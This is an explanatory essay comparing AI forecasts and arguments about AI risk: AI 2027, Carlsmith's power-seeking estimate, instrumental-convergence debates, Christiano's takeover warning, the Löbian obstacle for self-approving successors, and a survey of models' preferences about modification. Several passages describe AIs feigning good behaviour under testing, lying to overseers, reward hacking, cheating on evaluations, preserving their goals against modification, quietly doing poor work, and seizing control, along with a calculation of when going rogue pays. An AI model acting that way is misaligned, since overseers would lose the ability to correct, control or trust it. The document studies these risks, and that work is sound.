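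*AI 2027* was less accurate about OpenBrain's lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain is 3–9 months ahead of its competitors, so its internal decisions matter more than anyone else's. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, starts instead with several rival AIs, because no single American company dominated the field in early 2026. With more rivals, a forecaster has to guess the goals of more agents and account for more possible alliances among them.

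The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. When they published, 2027 was their most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. By September 2025, Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that his median for AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was 2029 and that he put 10–20% on a long plateau. He cited improvements to his team's timelines model and a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down while the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up.

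The dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimates slightly more. These milestones differ, so the dates don't form one series. They also concern only when AIs will be able to do the work. A two-year delay doesn't change the argument about Agent-4's goals, though it gives people more time to respond.

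### A forecast built on adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the delay between inventing a technology and changing the world with it. Researchers find new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to rearrange their work around those products. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades because they put motors into buildings laid out for steam power. The large gains came after they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. On this view, AI's effects will also take decades, and faster progress in the laboratory won't shorten the wait by much.

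None of this requires a theory of what AIs want, because the forecaster studies the history of hospitals, courts and firms. Operators can also make AI safer without such a theory, by limiting what it can access, monitoring it, and building in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI would have to prove reliable in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that one that dangerously misread its instructions would fail early. They regard deception by AIs as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release.

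A few months after *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. They also doubted that there was much middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

By November 2026 the position had developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They give the example of drug development, where the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases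 and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask how to make them faster.

They doubt that progress will run away because AI has improved very fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result, like METR's with new evaluations, is evidence that AI research is not close to being fully automated. However, the test used 2026 models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it as models improve.

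K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had described another path to advanced AI without a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Developing new AI would itself be a set of such services, so AI could speed up its own improvement, and the collection could come to cover nearly everything people can do, without any single system having long-range goals of its own.

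Drexler argued only that people wouldn't need such a system to get the benefits, not that nobody could build one. Developers have since moved some way from his services model, selling agents that take on a week's work and choose the steps themselves, because customers would rather delegate a project than assemble it from parts. Still, a company that gives each agent a narrow assignment, a budget and a deadline is doing roughly what Drexler described. The services model holds up better as advice about how to build AI than as a forecast.

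### Each side's best objection

The most serious complaint about *AI 2027* is that its capable AIs gain power too easily. The oversight committee and then the military give way to Agent-5, and then both governments waive their rules so that robots can build factories. Each step takes only months. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of thinking "technological determinism", because it assumes that no obstacle matters once the AI is clever enough.

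The charge is only partly fair, because AI 2027 does include bottlenecks, along with an agent that works to remove them. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 50 times human speed accelerate research only about 50-fold, because experiments need scarce computing power. New medicines still go through the FDA at a pace AI 2027 calls "excruciatingly slow". But the charge holds against the timetable, which requires several large institutions to yield in quick succession. AI 2027 had much less evidence for that than for its trends in computing.

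In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi trace the idea of a superintelligence with its own goals to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's, and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. This origin may explain why people find the idea attractive, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that institutions could slow earlier technologies down because those technologies weren't trying to get past them. Any lobbying for electric motors, for example, had to come from people such as factory owners. If some AIs pursue goals and are good at politics, they could promote their own adoption, so past rates of adoption may be a poor guide.

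Adoption can also be fast where few institutions can slow it. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to protect patients or persuade customers. Anthropic gave Claude a large share of its research within six months. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 and Agent-5 are both created inside a company like this, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, doesn't delay them.

### What a forecast without agents assumes

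Some forecasts can leave out superintelligent agents and stay neutral about them. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly by measurable performance on economically valuable work, and deliberately not by autonomous pursuit of goals. This lets them discuss when AGI might arrive without taking a position on what goals it would have.

A forecast of how society will look after decades of AI can't be neutral about superintelligent agents, because agents working against people would change the outcome. Anyone who predicts gradual adoption is also predicting either that such agents won't arise or that people will be able to contain them if they do.

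Narayanan and Kapoor openly predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction concerns the limits of any AI, whatever its goals, and experiments can test it. But it may not rule out *AI 2027*, because Agent-5 mostly tells officials that OpenBrain's AI is trustworthy and that America must beat China, which many of them already believe. When they agree, they believe they are acting in their own interests.

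The argument that an AI must first prove itself in minor jobs has a similar gap. Such trials work well for catching an AI that is clumsy or takes instructions too literally, but Agent-4 passes them because it knows that good behaviour will bring it more responsibility. The trials' reliability therefore depends on whether the AI has aims of its own and can tell when someone is watching. A forecaster who relies on the trials has to answer these questions about the AI's goals and abilities, even if the answers are optimistic.

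The two sides agree more about how to control AI than their reputations suggest. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", OpenBrain deals with Agent-4 through fairly ordinary engineering. It cuts the copies off from their shared memory, asks each one the same questions separately, and catches them in contradictory lies. Then it builds a weaker model that has to reason in readable English. Narayanan and Kapoor could endorse most of this. They differ from Kokotajlo's team largely in their forecast of whether people would do it in time with a competitor two months behind.

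Leaving out goals makes the forecaster's model of AI much less detailed. Kokotajlo's team needs Agent-4 to have certain kinds of goals and DeepCent-2 to care little about Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor need no such details, but their claim has to hold for every powerful AI that anyone builds, whatever its goals. Kokotajlo's team could agree on little about AI goals, so a forecast that doesn't depend on them is worth having. However, that forecast is only as good as the evidence that controls will work on systems more capable than any they have been tried on.

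Neither forecast depends on distant superintelligences. In *AI 2027*, every AI whose goals matter is developed in an American or Chinese data centre before 2030, and its makers or rivals can inspect it, at least in principle. Even the secret bargains between AIs depend on exchanging messages and checking hardware. *AI 2027* mentions minds elsewhere in the universe only once, in the last lines of the race ending, where it predicts no aliens within about fifty million light years of the galaxy's edge, and the plot does not depend on that prediction.

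## Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

Kokotajlo's team described one detailed scenario, but estimating the probability of a disaster requires considering many. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability.

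The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. It makes plans and carries them out, and it understands fairly well what it could gain from having power over people. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true.

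| Premise | Probability | Running product | What the assessor must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | Technology |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | People and markets |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Agents, and the people who judge them |
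| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Agents, and how people respond |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Agents, and how people respond |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | What makes a future valuable |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5% and said he might add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

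### How far the agent premises move the total

The first two premises don't depend on any theory of what AIs want. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second is that people may not need planning agents, since collections of specialised systems, much like Drexler's services, might do the same work.

Premises 3 to 5 do need such a theory, but it isn't enough to assess them. Carlsmith gives the fourth a 35% chance of being false, largely because of human behaviour. He expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he is pessimistic about international coordination and thinks careless developers would put pressure on careful ones. The third premise depends more directly on the agents. For example, an AI might look safe because it is pretending, but only if it cares about what happens after its release and can keep pretending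 throughout testing.

Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%, and cutting it to 10% lowers the total to 1.3%. But someone who changes their mind about what advanced agents seek will probably change all three agent premises together. With each of them at 80% the total is 25%, and with each at 20% it is 0.4%. Someone who became certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else would get only 9.9%. Most of the possible disagreement about the total is therefore about agents and how well people can control them.

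Carlsmith warns against relying on the exact figures. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower overall probability. He also notes that most people he discusses AI with already worry about it, which may have raised his estimate.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

Instrumental convergence is the standard answer to the objection that nobody can estimate the agent premises without knowing what the agents will want. Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012).

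Bostrom starts by claiming that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a forecaster can't work out an AI's goal from its intelligence. However, some means help with nearly every goal. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi will calculate more if it stays switched on, and more still if it gets extra computers. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a version of it that wanted something else would calculate fewer digits. Bostrom's list of such means includes survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, which later writers often group as power. A forecaster under Vingean uncertainty still has to know the agent's goal, but if Bostrom is right, a forecaster can predict some of what an agent will pursue without knowing its goal.

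Carlsmith uses a narrower version. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends power only to town A. The fault is harmful, but the AI isn't trying to gain anything by it. The AI becomes far more dangerous if it also makes plans and realises it could serve town A better by breaking into other computers or keeping engineers away from its controls.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might teach an AI never to consider plans that involve seizing power, even when such plans would work. He doubts that this is easy, because the AI would have to understand well what power could do for it and yet consistently overlook this when planning.

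### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that if we literally know nothing about a superintelligence's goals, we can treat them as a random draw from all possible goals. His imaginary agent, Sia, is perfectly rational. She is equally likely to want any outcome, and we learn nothing about the rest from knowing how much she wants one of them. Gallow proves that, for any two one-off acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing.

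The odds change when Sia will have more choices to make later. Suppose a different prize comes up on each of five days, and she can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. She takes the first prize only if she likes it better than the other four, so if each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits four times out of five. Keeping her desires has a similar advantage. If she keeps them, she can choose a or b later, but if she changes them, her new self will choose a. Two of the three possible outcomes require keeping her desires, so if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three.

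Gallow also finds a slight bias towards acts with more predictable results, but none towards survival, resources or technology as such. Having more choices can conflict with staying alive. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she commits to a plan in advance, she will probably play.

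He concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false", although it is right about agents preserving their desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Thorstad's gap between useful and catastrophic

A means can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try for it, since he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

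- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue it.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Carlsmith's argument needs something like the third claim, but the usual reasoning directly supports only the first. Thorstad has many uses for money, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of objection. They compare AIs to states, which seek power but may still care enough about people elsewhere not to wipe out every rival.

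In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to close the gap with mathematics. They proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible situations, the best policy tends to keep options open. Shutdown leaves no options, so it is the best choice only under unusual rewards. They conjectured that agents following such policies would also gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the outside world, so the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to enter it, and people could make them safe by offering it. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so similar, then counting states is a poor way to predict how an agent would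 respond to shutdown.

Thorstad's other main objection is to the word "most". He values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disvalues robbing her. If those two values were swapped, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Similarly, the number of reward functions that favour resisting shutdown is little evidence of how often training produces them, because I. J. Good's designers and their successors won't choose goals at random.

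This objection succeeds against the theorems, but it leaves open what training does produce. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act when a task rewards something else. A model may explain why cheating is wrong and still cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol did cheat on METR's tasks.

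### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will give something up or take some risk to get there.

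This is compatible with Gallow's even odds, which apply to single acts with fixed prospects. Tarsney compares positions from which the agent will make further choices, and in such cases Gallow also finds a bias towards having more choices. They differ more over how much the agent may care about the way she reaches an outcome. Gallow allows that Sia might dislike interrupting her calculation of pi to conquer anyone, whereas Tarsney's main results assume that the agent cares only about where she ends up.

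Tarsney also proves a limit on his own defence. Often neither of two positions offers every option the other does, so which one an agent prefers depends on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50%, leaving a one in six chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding the outcome it hates. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is a half instead of a third. No ranking of the two positions by power can predict both choices.

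The problem becomes less serious as an agent gets close to absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent would have little reason to prefer any other position to one from which it could bring about almost anything, unless it expected to do very well without that power or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a useful guide to the behavior of an AI with a good chance of near-total control, but tells us little about an AI with many strong rivals.

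### When going rogue would pay

Carlsmith has since accepted part of this criticism. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he says he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An AI with some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to, so he sets out three groups of conditions for it to go rogue.

The first concerns agency. The AI must make plans, stick to them and consider plans that involve seizing power. The second concerns motivation. The AI must care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code gains little from a plan that takes a month. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions, because companies want systems that can carry out long projects.

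He is less sure of the third group, which concerns incentives. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and escape with $10 million. She weighs how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is in her job. A simple way to write her decision is that she steals if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

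where p is her chance of success, A is the value of the money to her, I is her dislike of what she must do to get it, F is the cost of failure and S is the value of carrying on as normal. If A is 100, I is 20, F is 50 and S is 10, she steals once p exceeds 46%. If her employer makes the job better, so that S is 40, p has to exceed 69%.

The same calculation applies to an AI, and it explains why the classic argument assumed a very powerful one. If a superintelligence could take over the world easily and in many ways, p would be close to 1 and the consequences of failure would hardly matter. It could also choose a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing, so the term I would be small. It would then attempt a takeover as long as it preferred ruling the world to its best alternative. For a weaker AI, the other terms matter too, and people can influence them. They can try to shape what the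 AI wants and can also limit its options, much as societies teach children that theft is wrong and also put locks on doors.

This makes the agent premises in the 2021 report depend heavily on how far AI gets ahead of everyone else. A forecaster who expects one AI to gain an overwhelming lead should give those premises higher probabilities than someone who expects many AIs of similar strength, even if they agree about AI goals.

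### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much higher estimate over three nights of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and called this his most important sentence. By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as unable to stop them as one citizen is to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought there was a substantial risk even within a year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

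This is far above Carlsmith's figure, and faster progress explains only part of the difference. The probabilities of Carlsmith's three agent premises multiply to 10.4%, his original estimate of the chance of a takeover once people can build APS systems and want to. To reach 50%, they would have to average about 79% each. Christiano's equivalent estimate must be higher than 50%, because his 50% also allows for the possibility that sufficiently powerful systems don't arrive within the three years.

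He worries partly about how companies train AI now. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he discussed reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. He expected that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

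An argument from training avoids most of Gallow's and Thorstad's objections because it doesn't treat goals as a random draw. It also draws on the sort of evidence Gallow asked for when he wrote that the dangers of AI call for "more careful empirical work". Researchers can count how often a model cheats, change the training and count again.

Christiano's case is weak at the step from cheating to takeover. A reward-seeker, an AI that aims at whatever its grader rewards, might want only a good score on its current task, in which case it wouldn't meet Carlsmith's condition about caring over a long enough period. Christiano's case is stronger on p, the chance of success. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He also said people would have very little chance of competing with such systems or controlling them. If he is right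 about that, p is close to 1, and even a fairly weak desire for power could be enough for an AI to attempt a takeover.

### The agents in the estimate

Carlsmith needs to know roughly how often the AI systems that companies build and release would seek power, and how often they would succeed. None of these estimates requires predicting what a particular AI would do on a particular day. A coarse model can supply the rough frequencies, though the disagreement between Carlsmith and Christiano shows how uncertain such a model still is. The random desires of Gallow's Sia only represent ignorance about an AI that people here might create, rather than every possible mind, including those nobody will ever build. Evidence about training can replace these random desires.

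Carlsmith's report comes closest to discussing a wider population of minds under its sixth premise. Very capable agents might treat weaker ones well for game-theoretic reasons, if their choices are correlated with those of other agents. Carlsmith finds this idea complicated to evaluate, and thinks it would be unwise to rely on it when AIs are much more powerful than people. Lowering the sixth premise from 95% to 80% because of this idea would reduce the total from 5.1% to 4.3%.

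## An AI that must approve its successor

An AI that designs its own successor has to judge one particular system that will be smarter than it is, whereas an estimate like Carlsmith's covers many AI systems at once. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has to make sure that Agent-5 will be loyal to it. If people hand the whole design process to AIs, the final system's goals will depend on how well each AI in the line judged the next.

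### Approving a system whose actions nobody can list

By Vinge's principle, the parent can't predict everything its smarter successor would do. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) contrast a drone with an AI general running an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But the general would have far more freedom and would come up with strategies that nobody had thought to check.

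The parent therefore has to approve the design based on a general claim that covers all the successor's actions without naming any, such as "whatever this system does, it will first establish that doing so is safe". In Arbital's terms, the successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers, phrases like "for every action". Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. *Vingean reflection* notes that Deep Blue's programmers relied on it too. Their task was easier than an AI parent's because Deep Blue was never going to design the next chess program.

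### Agents that act only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated the problem mathematically in a 2013 draft paper on "tiling agents". A property tiles if every agent with that property passes it on to its successor, much as identical tiles repeat across a floor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through a simple version.

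Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A separate program, the suggester, looks for something better and must supply a proof that

value of the proposed action ≥ value of the default action

where "value" means expected value by the agent's own goals. The agent checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. The suggester can be brilliant and untrustworthy, because a bad suggestion won't come with a valid proof. As long as everything the agent's theory proves is true, the agent never does worse than its default. An action is "safe" below if it meets this standard.

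Building a successor is just another action, so it needs a proof too. Suppose the successor has the same design as the parent but a better suggester. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its default action or an action it has proved safe.
2. Anything the successor proves safe really is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its default.
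4. The successor's default is at least as good as the parent's, so building the successor is safe.

Human engineers would accept this argument, and would have used the same one to justify building the parent, but the parent cannot get past step 2.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the parent and successor use the same theory T, meaning the same axioms and rules of proof. For step 2, the parent has to prove this in T, for any statement X about the safety of an action:

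If T proves X, then X.

Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent theory T strong enough for arithmetic can prove the conditional "if T proves X, then X" only for statements X that it already proves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how this result extends Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that no such theory can prove its own consistency. If X is the false statement 0 = 1, the conditional means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1, which a consistent theory can't do.

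The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves "If T proves X, then X" for some X, and let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then X". The following argument works inside T. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and from these two facts T proves X. By the conditional, X then follows. So if T proves S, then X, which is what S states. T has therefore proved S. It also proves that it proves S, so it proves X.

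The argument works for any statement X. For example, X could be "every possible action is at least as good as the default". A parent that adopted the conditional as a general axiom could prove this and would then approve anything, including a disaster. Without the axiom, a parent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, however harmless the change. This is the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent's later self as another successor, so the obstacle affects even an agent that never changes its own code.

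The same theorem can help agents trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When two copies meet, their code guarantees that if the theory proves they both cooperate, they will. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves that they both cooperate, so they do. The circular reasoning does no harm here because the programs make the statement true by acting on its proof. A parent can't make its successor's actions safe by acting on a proof that they are safe.

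Too much self-trust causes trouble even without formal logic. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent's only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. If it waits, it will face the same choice again with the same code. It reasons that waiting is fine because its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that a still later self will. But each later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent limited by the Löbian obstacle can't prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action, which in this example is to press the button. A good remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

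### A short chain of successors

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent has. Let T0 be the standard axioms of mathematics. T1 is T0 plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, and T2 is T1 plus the same axiom about T1.

Agent A uses T2 and is considering a successor, B, which uses T1. B will act only if T1 proves the action safe, and T2 includes the axiom that whatever T1 proves is true. A can therefore complete step 2 and approve B. This approval covers everything B will do, including building its own successor, C, which A knows nothing about. B can approve C in the same way if C uses T0. But C has no axiom that lets it trust T0 or anything that reasons like it, so it can't approve a successor by this argument, and the chain ends after two approvals.

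A weaker theory doesn't make a successor less intelligent in the ordinary sense. C might run a million times faster than A and find proofs in T0 that A would never have found. But each generation allows one fewer future rewrite than the one before it. Fallenstein and Soares start a chain at T7, which allows seven rewrites. Starting at T1000 would allow a thousand, but the designers would still have to guess in advance how many were enough.

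### Partial remedies

Fallenstein avoided running out of theories by constructing an endless sequence of them. Each theory proves only true statements and can prove that the next one's theorems are true, provided they have a limited form, which says that something a computer can check holds at every moment. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, but "the agent will press the button eventually" can't, which excludes the claim behind the procrastination paradox. This is an advance, though engineers would have to express everything they want the parent to prove in the permitted form.

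Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concede in its *New report* (2015) that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs. Reasoning with probabilities does not necessarily avoid the problem. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others described a system that gives probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. It avoids contradiction because it can estimate its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. No computer could run this system, and Fallenstein showed that it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

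Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is computable. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities as it computes for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk by betting against the probabilities. The method handles many questions about its own beliefs well. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that its early beliefs can be almost anything. An attempt to build a suitable decision-maker on it also did not produce a tiling theorem.

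Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't choose to modify the other when given the chance. They consider an agent that maximises expected value and takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It makes one decision at a time and doesn't know what it will decide later, only that it will use the same rule. Under several assumptions, they prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

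The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each modification may change only one later decision, and the agent must know how valuable its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A later research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows a small error in the estimate. A modification can then look better than leaving the agent alone, but by no more than that error. Even so, the theorem mainly gives an agent reasons to keep its present decision rule, and is less useful to an agent that wants to hand over to something smarter with a different rule.

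*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses programs that refer to their own code to prove an impossibility result about agents that must verify each change before making it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposes that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even while it rewrites itself.

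Amin's approach may avoid part of the problem. If engineers keep a fixed proof checker outside the AI, they can decide to trust the checker's theory, and the AI never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The engineers would still have to state what each proof must establish, which is feasible for "this program never opens a network connection" but much harder for "this program will not work against people".

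### Would an AI want a successor?

The discussion so far has assumed that the parent wants a successor and only lacks a way to justify it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) questions whether the parent would want one. Its author, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the usual claim that greater ability helps with almost any goal. But he argues that a more capable AI with different goals could be as dangerous to its parent as the parent is to people. An AI that understood this and couldn't make sure its successor shared its goals would have a reason not to improve itself.

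The strength of this reason depends on the AI's prospects. Suppose it has a probability s of achieving its goals if it stays as it is. A successor would achieve them with probability g if it shared them, and not at all otherwise. If q is the probability that the successor shares the goals, building it is worthwhile when

q × g > s

If g is 90% and s is 60%, the AI needs to be at least 67% sure that its goals will survive. If s is only 10%, 11% is enough. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose, so Salib's argument is weakest for such an AI.

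Salib argues that an AI couldn't count on improving itself in small steps and reversing any that changed its goals, because the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. The AI might stop before such a change if it could see it coming, but it would probably need to understand its own parameters much better than anyone now does. Salib told Lawfare that the danger from self-improvement is somewhat lower than the standard story implies if AIs can grasp this risk before they can improve themselves. If they can improve themselves first, an AI could change itself before it understood the risk.

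Some improvements hardly put an AI's goals at risk, such as running on more chips or using a faster algorithm that provably gives the same answers. An AI with a simple goal may also find it easier to check that its successor shares that goal. The risk of building a successor with different goals could therefore restrain an AI with complicated, humanlike values more than one that wants something simple and strange.

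The argument also assumes that the AI cares what happens after it is gone. A reward-seeker that wants only a high score on its current task has no such reason to refuse. If only some AIs hesitate, the others will improve first. Contrary to Salib, *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though perhaps not in ways people would like.

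The most serious difficulty for Salib's argument is that the AI may not get to decide whether its successor is built. Companies train new models without asking the old ones, and would probably continue if a model objected. A reluctant AI could still refuse to help or quietly do poor work, and its developers might then have to rely on a less scrupulous model. Salib gives a good reason why some AIs would hesitate, but it doesn't follow that self-improvement will stop.

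### Asking 22 models how they would like to change

In late 2025 a tester asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI to rate how much they would want to be modified to have more of a trait, and then less of it. The models used a five-point scale and rated 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "intelligent". The tester had scored each trait by judgment on how much it made an AI aligned and how much it made one capable, and compared these scores with the models' answers.

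All the models opposed becoming more dishonest, harmful or power-seeking, along with about 20 other clearly bad changes. Most wanted to be more helpful and honest but were neutral or negative about becoming more obedient or submissive.

The companies' models differed more in how closely their answers followed the alignment scores. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. Correlations ranged from about 0.62 to 0.73 for Anthropic's models and from 0.51 to 0.67 for Google's. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini had the highest correlation, 0.73, but the larger GPT-5.1 had 0.58. xAI's Grok 4.1 had a correlation of 0.04, which the tester could not distinguish from zero.

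Some of this comes from how pleasant the words sound. A model might reject "deceptive" only because it sounds unpleasant. When the tester adjusted for how pleasant people find each word, the correlations for models from companies other than xAI shrank by 31% to 77% but stayed positive, while those for all the Grok models became negative. The tester concluded that companies train models towards these preferences, and that models would not develop them on their own. The Grok results support this, although xAI may have deliberately trained Grok away from the usual answers, which could have overridden a weak natural tendency.

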